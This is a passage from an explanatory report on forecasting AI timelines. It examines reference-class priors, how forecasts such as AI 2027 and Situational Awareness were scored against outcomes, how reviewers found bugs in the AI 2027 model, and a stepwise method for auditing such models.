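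The objection is that the forecast depends mostly on the choice of comparison. AGI has a few per cent chance by 2036 if it resembles other ambitious research projects, but an economic explosion around 2047 is nearly certain if the right comparison is the whole history of the world economy. Roodman (2026), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, describes the conventional expectation for this century as growth settling at 2.5% a year or less. That forecast also extends past trends, but more recent ones. A reader of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* proposed another comparison. If the number of people interested in when AGI will arrive grows exponentially, most of them live shortly before it does, so anyone asking the question should expect AGI soon.

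Each of these arguments can be internally sound, but the historical record can't show which class AI belongs to. Forecasters can average across classes, as Davidson did, but they then need to justify the weights. Davidson acknowledged that he had only intuition to support his. The data can still rule out the worst choices. Roodman's curve has predicted too much growth for decades, and counting Bronze Age years at full weight is plainly wrong. The range that remains, Davidson's 1% to 18%, is too wide to settle most decisions.

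### What AI progress to 2026 changes

Davidson's formula counts the six years since 2020 as six more failures. With k = 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 has therefore fallen from 4.2% to 2.6%, even though AI capabilities have grown rapidly. The formula's median remaining wait is also always at least as long as researchers have already spent failing. In its calendar-year form, starting in 1956, the median now can't be earlier than the 2090s, whatever the first-year probability. Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026) reported in January that the forecasting site Metaculus put "strong AGI" at 2033.

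Using computing power as the unit helps less than one might expect. Davidson's cautious assumption was that by 2036 the largest training run would cost $100 million and use about 2,000 times as much computing power as GPT-3's. At the measured growth of 3.6-fold a year, companies would have reached that level in six years instead of 16. Yet if the same growth continues to 2036, his middle settings with a 1956 start give only about a 10% chance of AGI in the next ten years. The formula includes only how much computing power companies use, not what the resulting AI can do.

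Davidson offered 8% as a starting probability of AGI by 2036, for people to update on other evidence. He thought his near-term figures were too high, because the AI of 2021 was so far from AGI. By Bayes' rule, moving from 8% to 50% requires judging AI's progress since 2020 to be 11.5 times as likely if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. To reach 50% from 18% takes a factor of 4.6, and from 1% it takes 99. Many people could see the growth in time horizons and the signs of faster AI research as justifying a factor of ten, though probably not 99. A forecaster who still gives AGI by 2036 a low probability now needs a reason drawn from AI itself, such as a bottleneck in chips or in tasks that are hard to check.

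Progress so far can't show that 8% was the wrong starting estimate. AGI by 2036 would surprise someone who gave it an 8% chance, but events with that probability sometimes happen, and nobody can rerun the history of AI to see how often this one would. Fast progress in AI doesn't support Roodman's date either, because his curve predicts that economic growth would already be rapid. The weak economic signals are poor evidence against automated AI research in the next year or two. Stanford's lab deliberately tracks effects on the economy instead of leading indicators, and a company could automate its own research well before national accounts showed any change.

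## Scoring forecasts against what happened

People have started to grade the smaller predictions in AI 2027 that can be checked before its forecast takeoff in 2027, such as revenues and benchmark scores. It is too early to say whether the takeoff forecast itself was right.

### Measuring the pace

Lifland and Kokotajlo use a four-step method. They write a detailed trajectory, wait, and then check whether events are roughly following it or have gone somewhere else. If events are following it, they estimate how fast, and move the remaining dates to match. For a single item, this amounts to

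pace = time the scenario took to reach today's level ÷ time reality took.

When the AI Futures Project published AI 2027 in April 2025, OpenAI was worth $300 billion. In the scenario, the leading company reached $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI reached that value in October. Growth that was predicted to take about two and a half months took about six, and the prediction scored 44%.

The adjusted forecast is then

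new date = start date + (predicted date − start date) ÷ pace.

The takeoff in AI 2027 runs from the beginning to the end of 2027, or 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, it would run from 32 to 51 months after, or from late 2027 to mid-2029.

This assumes the pace stays the same. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected it to fall because they thought growth in training compute and staff would slow. When they used the AI Futures Model to account for that slowdown, the projected takeoff moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The adjusted date depends partly on the team's own model, so it is less useful as an independent check.

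The method also requires using the same measure throughout. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimated that the 50% time horizon was about 20 times as long on programming tasks that are easy and cheap to check as on METR's tasks. At 3.6 months per doubling, a factor of 20 equals about 16 months of progress. A grader who switched from METR's tasks to the easy-to-check ones could therefore conclude that AI was more than a year ahead of schedule, even if its abilities had not changed.

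Some forecasts, such as Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027, include no intermediate predictions to grade. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* therefore worked out what would have to happen along the way, and concluded that the prediction was unlikely to come true. An outsider's milestones are better than none, but a missed milestone doesn't necessarily mean the forecast is wrong, because the outsider may have misjudged what had to happen first.

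### AI 2027 at about two-thirds speed

Lifland and Kokotajlo published their first grading in February 2026, using results up to the end of 2025.

| Item | Prediction and outcome | Pace |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $18 billion a year predicted, about $20 billion at OpenAI | Slightly ahead |
| Time horizon (80%) | Close to the model's trajectory, well below the published graph | 104% or 66% |
| Computing power | As predicted, except perhaps the largest training run | Mostly on pace |
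| Valuation | $500 billion predicted for June 2025, reached in October | 44% |
| Coding benchmark (SWE-bench Verified) | 85% predicted for mid-2025, 74.5% achieved | Far behind |
| Uplift in AI research | At the end of 2025, about where the scenario had started | 17% |

The overall score of 65% depends on how the predictions are combined. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, which mostly grew as expected. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average by category, which gives 58% to 66%. They reasonably wanted to give computing power less weight, because they are less sure what AI can do with a given amount of it than how much there will be. The takeoff would begin in May 2027 at 84% and in April 2028 at 58%.

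The two scores for the time horizon, 104% and 66%, come from the same measurements. The 104% score compares them with simulations in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, and the 66% score compares them with the graph that contained an error. Adjusting the March 2027 date by the first score gives February 2027, and adjusting it by the second gives early 2028, so the faulty graph alone makes a difference of about a year.

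Even the higher score was weak evidence for the model. On the same trajectory, the 80% horizon reaches about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026, but METR's November figures suggest eight hours or less. An early match is also consistent with either a superexponential or an exponential curve.

Uplift scored so badly mainly because the forecasters' starting estimate was too high. When they wrote the scenario, METR had not yet published its trial in which AI tools slowed developers down. They later lowered their estimate for early 2025, which left their estimate for the end of the year close to the scenario's starting value. The AI Futures Project said that uplift had grown significantly during 2025 and that the score was arguably too harsh. The score does understate how fast uplift grew, but the forecast's starting estimate was still wrong.

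A pace below 100% doesn't mean that the forecasters were overconfident. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues later added a note to *AI 2027* (2025) explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were later. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario. Kokotajlo's median for the start of the takeoff was 2028, one year later than in the story. That implies a pace of 21 ÷ 33, or 64%, which is almost exactly the February score.

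Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of the scenario's qualitative predictions to be on pace. AI agents appeared in 2025 and were unreliable, as predicted. The race was closer than expected, with the leading US company at most two months ahead instead of three to nine. Readers pointed out another error. In the scenario, the leading company uses its best model internally for months before releasing anything comparable, but the public was actually getting new models much sooner. The team agreed and said it had forgotten to include this.

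### The August and November updates

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated the pace at roughly 70% to 90%, depending on which metrics they used and how they averaged them. At their central figure of 75%, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and Kokotajlo moved his forecast one month earlier to account for this.

Part of the rise from 65% may come from a change in which predictions were scored. The team dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the coding score prediction, which had gone badly, and the computing predictions for late 2025, most of which had gone well. Dropping expired predictions is reasonable if the aim is to measure the current pace, but it means the two scores don't measure the same thing. The team's largest error in August was in predicting how much the public would care about AI, although they suspected they had chosen a poor poll to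 measure it. The scenario also has China's government consolidating the country's AI companies, which had not happened by mid-2026.

Actual revenue continued to exceed the scenario's forecast. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the largest AI company in the scenario earns $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year.

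By November, the weakest item had become one of the strongest. Lifland and colleagues calculated that the speed-up implied by METR's assessment of Anthropic was five months ahead of the scenario. That is 24 months of scenario progress in 19 months, a pace of 126%, up from 17% in February. Some of the change is real, since AI tools improved a great deal in 2026, but the two scores also rest on different evidence. The February score used the forecasters' own estimate of uplift, while the November score used METR's estimate for Anthropic alone. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

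This reversal is a problem for any method that multiplies a date by an average pace. In February, the forecasters expected that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to say confidently whether a takeoff would begin in 2027. Nine months later, one new measurement changed their forecasts more than all the graded items had.

### Three audits of *Situational Awareness*

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a reviewer of Carlsmith's report on catastrophic risk, gave only a 25% chance that the advanced AI it describes would be feasible by 2070. By June 2024 he had changed his mind, and in his essay *Situational Awareness* he called it "strikingly plausible" that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027.

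Aschenbrenner forecast AI progress by counting orders of magnitude. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, GPT-2's training took an estimated 4 × 10²¹ FLOP and GPT-4's between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵, an increase of 3.3 to 4 orders of magnitude in about four years. Aschenbrenner expected computing power to keep growing by half an order of magnitude a year, or 3.2-fold, and better algorithms to add another half. He added roughly another half for what he called "unhobbling", getting more out of a trained model by letting it reason step by step, use tools and work as an agent. Over the four years after GPT-4, that comes to about six orders of magnitude. He reasoned that another leap as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 could produce an AI able to do the work of an AI researcher.

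At least three people have audited the essay. The first audit appeared in June 2025, a year after the essay. *How did Leopold do?* (Harris, 2026) followed in March 2026, and *Situational Awareness* (Edison, 2026) appeared in June 2026.

| Prediction | June 2025 | Harris, March 2026 | Edison, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in computing power and algorithms | Roughly on pace | Algorithms ahead | On track |
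| Investment | On pace | Ahead | Ahead |
| Revenue | Several months behind | Behind | Behind |
| Open models fall away from the frontier | Not graded | Missed | Wrong |
| US government AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | Not graded | Behind, not yet due | Open |
| AI researcher or AGI by 2027 | Not graded | Unresolved | Open |

The agreement in the first row is weaker than it looks. The first auditor estimated algorithmic progress by multiplying efficiency gains reported in separate papers: 1.5-fold from better optimisers, 2-fold from a more efficient model design and 1.2-fold from better data. The auditor's optimistic total was 10-fold. Gundlach and colleagues found that multiplying gains this way overstates their combined effect. The auditor also spread the gains over 15 months, although 27 months had passed since GPT-4's release. Over 27 months, they amount to 0.24 to 0.44 orders of magnitude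 a year, below the 0.5 that Aschenbrenner predicted.

Aschenbrenner may still have been right, since Epoch AI's estimate of threefold yearly progress equals 0.48 orders of magnitude a year. But the audit did not show this, and Edison's verdict on this item relied on the audit. The figure for unhobbling is even less certain, because the first auditor considered anything from 0.2 to 0.9 orders of magnitude a year plausible. Over four years, that range runs from a 6-fold to a 4,000-fold gain, so almost any outcome would have counted as on track.

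Whether Aschenbrenner's revenue prediction came true depends on when the auditors counted and whether they counted single companies or the whole industry. He had predicted $100 billion a year by mid-2026. In March, Harris put the best figure at $60 billion and at first called this Aschenbrenner's clearest miss. He softened the wording after a reader pointed out that three months remained and that being off by less than a factor of two was not bad. Todd reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion by July, so the prediction came true almost on time if it was about the industry. Harris had compared it with the revenue of single companies, and by that standard it failed, since even Anthropic was well short in September.

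Aschenbrenner's clearest error was about open models, whose weights anyone can download. He expected them to fade as US companies kept their algorithms secret. Edison found that the best Chinese open models were only three to six months behind. A reader replied that open models were still too far behind the frontier for this to be a clear miss. Edison had already acknowledged that Aschenbrenner was right if he meant only that the very frontier would stay proprietary. Edison graded the broader claim because Aschenbrenner's case for locking down AI companies depends on secrecy giving the US a lasting lead. Edison also said in advance that a gap of more than 18 months for two generations of models in a row would reopen the verdict.

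AI systems did much of this auditing. Harris had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, write the substantive analysis and Google's Gemini criticise it. Edison also used Claude to gather evidence. The two audits are not fully independent, because they drew on the same AI and the same public reports, though using AI this way does not make their verdicts wrong.

### Forecasts made without a model

A model is worth building only if it forecasts better than people who simply state a number. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked 421 people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI analysed the answers. Most respondents came from the site's audience, and half of them expected AI to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

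| Question | Latest figure given | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning research tasks (RE-Bench) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Coding (SWE-bench Verified) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybersecurity (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Computer use (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| Hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
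| Americans naming technology as the top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts of benchmark scores were good on the whole, but revenue was almost twice the median forecast. Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Only 58% of the revenue ranges contained it, compared with 70% to 87% for the other numerical questions.

About half of the revenue error came from an outdated starting figure. The survey gave 2024 revenue as $4.7 billion, based on OpenAI's revenue from August, but the year-end total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given $22 billion from the correct starting figure. Revenue actually grew about 4.8-fold, which accounts for the rest of the error. Ajeya Cotra, who finished third, also forecast too little revenue, at $17 billion. She wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence,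 that she had "completely bombed" that question and had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks.

AI 2027 made the same kind of error as the survey on the coding benchmark, and a much smaller one on revenue. This is some evidence that working out a detailed scenario helps, though the team published months after the survey opened and had newer figures.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament covers a longer period and includes more experienced forecasters. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that AI beat expectations on all four of the AI benchmarks and contests it highlights. The most surprising result was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%. Across the four questions, superforecasters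 gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

Taken singly, each of the four questions favours the experts' view of AI over the superforecasters' by only between two to one and four to one. The combined odds would be about 65 to 1 if the questions were independent, but all four depended on how fast language models improved. Over all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. The forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected green hydrogen to be far cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did.

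Individual participants did no better than a formula that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. The median of many forecasts was much more accurate but did not clearly beat the trend formula. The formulas had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Still, this supports comparing any elaborate model with a simple extension of the current trend.

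Trend lines fail when people choose the wrong trend. Todd says that in early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so many of his forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one, and they were too low. Most members of a forecasting panel he joined in August 2025 expected the 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. If the horizon is now eight hours, their forecast was too low by a factor of less than three, while the trajectory that matched AI 2027 was too high by a factor of about 15. Both forecasts were too low on revenue. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed that by July.

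Neither approach prepared people for the progress in mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution by its AI agents to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%.

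### How scorecards mislead

Forecasters who grade themselves choose which predictions to score, how to measure them and how to average the results. In February, the AI Futures Project made most of these choices to its own disadvantage, and it published a spreadsheet so that readers could redo the calculations. Predictions with no clear measure are a more serious problem. The team counted the scenario's prediction about bioweapons as on track because OpenAI and Anthropic had raised their risk levels. A reader replied that the companies had acted as a precaution, and that Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out the need for stricter safeguards. Another reader told Lifland and Kokotajlo that nobody can grade a claim about a model's alignment the way they can grade one about revenue.

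A new version of a model can also change what counts as on schedule. If AI progressed at the pace described in AI 2027, the AI Futures Project's April 2025 model put the 80% time horizon at three working weeks by the end of 2026, and its December replacement put it at about a year. A horizon of 500 hours would be ahead of schedule under the first model and behind schedule under the second. The team has also changed its headline milestone twice, so a later date doesn't always mean the forecasters expect slower progress.

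Scoring only famous predictions gives a distorted picture of forecasters. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI. Of the five settled by August 2026, only the prediction of an olympiad gold medal had come true. The four misses included Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Bold claims with short deadlines attract attention and tend to fail, so the 20% success rate is weak evidence about more careful forecasts. The tournament avoided this problem by fixing its questions in advance.

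Correct inputs don't prove a model's conclusion. Aschenbrenner was right about investment, but his step from six orders of magnitude to an AI researcher was a judgment that can't be checked by counting chips. Cotra also predicted spending and hardware prices well, but her date now looks too late. Good short-term accuracy doesn't settle the larger questions either. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted benchmarks about as well as people who expected it later. In the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about existential risk.

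AI 2027 has the same gap between its early predictions and its conclusion. The scenario mostly continues existing trends until the end of 2026, and in 2027 AI starts to speed up AI research. Finding that progress has run at 65% or 90% of the predicted pace tests the trend predictions. The dates for superintelligence depend on the later speedup, and so far the main evidence on that is METR's estimate for a single company.

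## Which reviews found the errors

It takes years to learn whether a forecast was right, so people who have to use one sooner depend on reviewers. Reviews of these models have had mixed results. Hundreds of people read drafts of AI 2027, and none raised the problems that titotal later found in its timelines model. Two outsiders, titotal and Peter Johnson, worked through the published model and found errors within three months. Fixing the errors moved one of the model's median dates by more than two years.

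### What readers of drafts caught

Cotra's technical reviewers argued most about how long the training tasks would have to be, which was sensible because the training requirement depends heavily on it. But her low figure for algorithmic progress stayed in the report. Anyone could open the spreadsheet and code after she released her draft in 2020, yet it took about two years for Hobbhahn to predict faster algorithmic progress than she had assumed. Cotra had even said which part of the model she had spent the least time on, so a reviewer could have started there.

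Carlsmith's reviewers had less to inspect, because his whole model was six probabilities and the text defending them. They pointed out that his premises left out some scenarios and that a long chain of premises might push the estimate down, but they couldn't show that any one probability was wrong. Open Philanthropy published the reviews with their numbers, so readers can see which premises the reviewers disagreed about, and Good Judgment could later put the same questions to superforecasters.

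The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page credits hundreds of reviewers and lists about 80 by name, including Cotra, Carlsmith and Karnofsky. They mostly reviewed the scenario. Lifland later estimated that the timelines model had received about 5% as much effort as the scenario. The team sent the model's write-up to everyone who saw the later drafts, but he thought almost none of them had looked at it. A long list of reviewers is little evidence about a model unless it includes what each person checked.

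### A second forecast with the same code

The AI Futures Project also asked FutureSearch, a forecasting company, to estimate the model's inputs separately. FutureSearch's median date for the arrival of a superhuman coder was January 2032 within the model and late 2033 after allowing for outside factors such as government intervention. Lifland's dates were December 2028 and 2030. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) presents the estimates side by side. The table gives each forecaster's median, in months, for the steps that remain after AI matches the best human on RE-Bench.

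| Step | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer time horizon | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Work without ready-made feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialised skills | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Lower cost and higher speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Rough total | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

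FutureSearch expected the time horizon to grow faster than Lifland did, so its later date came entirely from the other steps. Its largest disagreement was about feedback. Schwarz reasons in *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* that if a software task takes a person six months, producing training data for it or checking an AI's attempts could take about as long. FutureSearch also expected the price of running a model of fixed ability to fall about tenfold a year, while the other forecasters started from 50-fold.

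Later work partly supports FutureSearch on the cost-and-speed step. In December 2025, Lifland added a note saying that he had reasoned about that step incorrectly. Instead of 6.9 months, the corrected calculation gives about nine months with one set of data and 22 with another. FutureSearch's figure of 13.5 months is between the two.

However, FutureSearch used the same method and code as the others, and the AI Futures Project had mainly asked it for parameter values. It could therefore expose doubtful inputs but was unlikely to find a faulty equation. When the team rebuilt the model in December 2025, Lifland's inputs gave a date of December 2031, a month before FutureSearch's. The match is mostly a coincidence, because FutureSearch's date came from assuming larger gaps, while the new model's came from correcting the research speed-up and adding limits on computing power.

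Readers could easily overlook how much the forecasters disagreed. A reply quoted in *Comments on AI 2027* points out that the FutureSearch forecasters did not write the scenario. According to FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), the other forecasters moved towards FutureSearch's date during 2025, then two of them moved back by about a year and a half in April 2026. FutureSearch moved from 2032 to 2031, citing several real events that resembled the scenario, such as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. These events are weaker grounds for changing a forecast than new values for the steps in the table.

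### Two people who examined the model

*Timelines Forecast* credits Johnson with suggesting or inspiring all the changes Lifland made on 7 May 2025, about five weeks after publication. The largest change, accounting properly for diminishing returns to research, delayed the median by 13 months in the simpler method, which extends the time horizon, and by eight months in the method the forecasters preferred. Together, the May changes delayed the medians by 18 and 15 months respectively.

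titotal read the roughly 300 lines of code that remained at the centre of the model and found the bug in the research speed-up. Lifland had meant the extra speed from AI to grow exponentially, from 0.1 in early 2025 to 7.5 at the superhuman coder. Halfway there, AI research would go 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or 1.87, times as fast as without AI. The code applied the exponential to the whole factor instead, from 1.1 to 8.5, which gives √(1.1 × 8.5), or 3.06. Fixing this delayed the median by another nine months.

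*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, which the team published in December 2025, gives the combined effect. Under the simpler method, Lifland's median moved back from August 2027 to November 2029, and his probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. Johnson's suggestions account for about two thirds of that delay, although titotal's critique is much better known.

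The AI Futures Project paid each of them $500. Its bounty programme had offered $100 for an error and at least $250 for changing the team's mind about an important forecast. That is a very small sum for a 27-month correction, but the bounty may not have prompted it. titotal first planned to ignore AI 2027 and wait for its predictions to fail, and began reading the code because the scenario kept spreading. A model that attracts less attention may never be examined this way.

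People can run a model's code and still miss its errors. Another reader tried the simulation, distrusted the superexponential curve and set its probability to about zero, but admits in *The Practical Value of Flawed Models* to missing how strange the curve was and many of the other problems. titotal went further by writing out the equation and plotting what it implied for the past. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Zvi Mowshowitz praised titotal for sharing the code behind the critique's graphs and letting the forecasters check the draft, which made it easier to find titotal's own mistakes.

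Prize contests offer much more money but have a different purpose. In 2022, the Future Fund, a grant-maker financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that bore on its basic assumptions about AI. FTX went bankrupt before the fund could pay. In 2023, Open Philanthropy held the AI Worldviews Contest, with $225,000 in prizes for essays on when AGI would arrive and how likely a catastrophe would be. Bates's essay on sampling Carlsmith-style probabilities was one of six winners. The others covered questions such as what interest rates imply about AI timelines. The contest rewarded new arguments, and none of the winning essays audited a particular model's code.

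| Review | What reviewers could see | Found | Missed | Time from publication to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's invited readers | Draft report | Doubts about task length | Algorithmic progress set too low | About 2 years, by someone else |
| Carlsmith's 12 reviewers | Text and six probabilities | Omitted scenarios, possible bias from the chain | Unknown, since outcomes can't yet test it | About a year after the draft |
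| Readers of AI 2027 drafts | Scenario, later the model's write-up | Objections to the story | Everything titotal found | None found in the model |
| FutureSearch | Write-up, code and inputs | Steps it thought too short | The speed-up bug | Before publication |
| Johnson | Published write-up and code | Diminishing returns | The speed-up bug | 5 weeks |
| titotal | Published write-up and code | Speed-up bug, runaway curve, unused fit, unrepresentative graph | A bug in the graph's own code | Under 3 months |
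| AI Worldviews Contest | Any public forecast | General arguments about dates and risk | Coding errors | Not aimed at one model |

### Errors that turned up in maintenance

The AI Futures Project found some errors itself because it kept using and changing its models. In late 2025, it discovered why the widely shared AI 2027 graph had an odd shape. The code made each doubling of the *logarithm* of the time horizon 15% easier, instead of each doubling of the horizon itself. titotal had noticed that the doubling times on the graph did not shrink by a constant 15%, but had not found the cause.

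The August 2026 update corrected two problems in the newer AI Futures Model, which was then eight months old. One was that the model let new algorithms improve AI immediately during takeoff, although a company first has to train a new AI with them. The AI Futures Project noticed this while simulating training runs to study policies that would limit computing power. Adding the training time made takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely.

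The other problem was a calibration shortcut that had become less accurate as AI improved. The model uses the recent past to estimate how much effective compute each doubling of the time horizon takes. The team had assumed that effective compute grew in that period at the rate human researchers would achieve without AI, which was easier to simulate. Actual growth was faster once AI began to speed up research noticeably, so the model underestimated how much effective compute each doubling takes. Because its forecast of future growth did include AI's help, this underestimate made its dates too early.

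Suppose effective compute grows by 1.2 orders of magnitude a year, but the shortcut assumes 1.0, and the horizon doubles three times a year. Ten more doublings then seem to need 3.3 orders of magnitude instead of 4, which makes the forecast date almost seven months too early. When AI contributed very little, no reviewer could have called this a serious error.

While preparing the same update, the forecasters realised that they had been answering different questions. Their documentation implied that the dates allowed for slowdowns such as government intervention, but some of them had been assuming that AI would advance as fast as technically feasible. They settled on the second assumption.

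### How well review works in other fields

Errors are normal in models of this kind. Raymond Panko's *What We Know About Spreadsheet Errors* collects audits of spreadsheets in everyday use, and they found errors in roughly nine out of ten. In Panko's *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (1999), 60 students looked for eight errors that he had planted in a spreadsheet. They caught 63% working alone and 83% in groups of three, but the groups did better only by pooling what their members had already found.

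If three people each missed 37% of errors, independently of one another, together they would catch 95% (1 − 0.37³). The observed rate was lower, which suggests that people tend to overlook the same errors. Adding reviewers with similar backgrounds and instructions therefore helps less than one would expect.

Reviewers catch more errors when each has a different job. Barry Boehm and Victor Basili's *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* (2001) reports that peer review catches about 60% of software defects, and that reviewers who each read from an assigned point of view, such as a tester's or a user's, catch 35% more than reviewers who aren't assigned one. A forecasting team could ask one person to check the equations and another to check the sources. These catch rates are probably too high for AI forecasts, because a planted error has a known correction, while nobody knows how much easier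 each doubling of the time horizon is than the last.

Competent people can also disagree without anyone making a mistake. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Raphael Silberzahn, Eric Uhlmann and colleagues gave 29 teams the same data and asked whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not, and their estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93. Nate Breznau, Eike Mark Rinke and colleagues (2022) ran a similar study with 73 teams on immigration and support for social policy. They recorded the teams' decisions in detail, but those decisions explained less than 5% of the variation in the results. Reading a list of someone's modelling choices is therefore a poor substitute for having another person build the model.

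Andrea Saltelli and colleagues have proposed a broader check called sensitivity auditing. The auditor does an ordinary sensitivity analysis and also asks who built the model and for what purpose, which assumptions they left unstated, whether they exaggerated or played down the uncertainty, and whether they answered the right question. An auditor would probably have asked why AI 2027's write-up showed a fitted RE-Bench curve that the code never used. The case for this method rests on worked examples, and there is no catch rate to compare with Panko's.

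### A review in eight steps

The steps below start with the cheapest checks. The times are rough guesses for someone who knows the subject and can run code.

1. **Rebuild the model in a few lines of arithmetic.** This takes an hour or two. For AI 2027, a single division would have shown how soon the time horizon becomes infinite. A short rebuild can't reveal a bug in code that does something different from the write-up.

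2. **List every input with its source and the hours someone spent on it.** The modeller can do this in half a day, while an outsider will have to ask. Cotra's list would have shown how little evidence and time lay behind her rate of algorithmic progress. The list won't include anything the modeller forgot, such as the time needed to train a new AI. Few hours also don't prove that a number is wrong. Cotra distrusted her hardware prices, which held up well.

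3. **Vary the inputs one at a time, then together.** With working code, this takes a few hours. AI 2027's forecasters fixed the reduction per doubling, although it was one of the inputs that moved the date most. When Lifland later sampled it too, the median moved by only one month, probably because high and low draws largely cancelled out. Someone who looked only at the median would have concluded that the input hardly mattered. Neither kind of test helps if the true value is outside the range, as it probably was for Cotra's algorithmic progress.

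4. **Feed in absurd values.** This takes minutes and would have exposed the runaway curve before publication, as the Reddit user's 15-nanosecond test did afterwards. A strange result still needs interpreting. The forecasters replied in *Response to titotal's critique* that an AI with a much shorter horizon should also have a longer doubling time. If each earlier doubling took correspondingly longer, going from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes would take about 160 years, which is a reasonable answer, but the code did not make that adjustment. The test also can't find errors that give plausible results, such as a growth rate that is three times too low.

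5. **Run a backcast.** titotal did this by making the simulation's daily time step negative, so it can take as little as an hour. The forecasters acknowledged that a backcast would have led them to the nine-month speed-up bug. A good fit can be luck, however. The bug had made past progress look slow, which happened to improve the exponential curve's match with the oldest data, and that match got worse once they fixed it. A backcast also can't test effects that have barely begun, such as the delay from retraining during takeoff.

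6. **Have someone else rebuild the model from the text alone.** Kwa built his eight-parameter model in about 15 hours, but a model with 33 parameters could take weeks. Anyone who redrew the AI 2027 graph from its caption would have got a different curve, and anyone who used the fitted RE-Bench curve would have got different dates. The speed-up bug might have survived, because the write-up also described the whole factor as growing exponentially. A failed rebuild is useful even if the cause is unclear. In 2013, the graduate student Thomas Herndon could not reproduce a famous result on public debt by Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff. When they sent him their spreadsheet, he found that one of its averages left out five countries.

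7. **Register predictions for the next year or two.** Writing them takes a few hours. Cotra's assumptions implied that matching GPT-3 would take about half as much computing power after 30 months. At the measured rate of threefold a year, it would take about a sixteenth, a difference large enough to notice even with poor data. The predictions should cover several parts of the model. Kokotajlo and colleagues invited bets on AI 2027, but worried that most offers came down to whether an intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 or 2028. Such bets can't show which input is wrong, and no short-term prediction tests what happens after full automation.

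8. **Set a date for regrading, and check the assumptions as well as the predictions.** Each round takes several days, and other work easily delays it. Kokotajlo and colleagues tentatively planned to update their forecasts every quarter, but the second-quarter update of 2026 came out in August. Regrading is the only step here that would have caught the calibration shortcut, and only if someone had written down when it would stop being safe, for example once AI speeds up research by more than 5%. It can't find an error in an assumption that nobody wrote down.

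## Deciding how much weight an estimate can bear

Even a careful review leaves some errors in a model, and people often have to act before anyone can check its forecast. Some forecasters and critics use such a model to rule out extreme views, while others think it should not influence decisions.

### Setting bounds and making small updates

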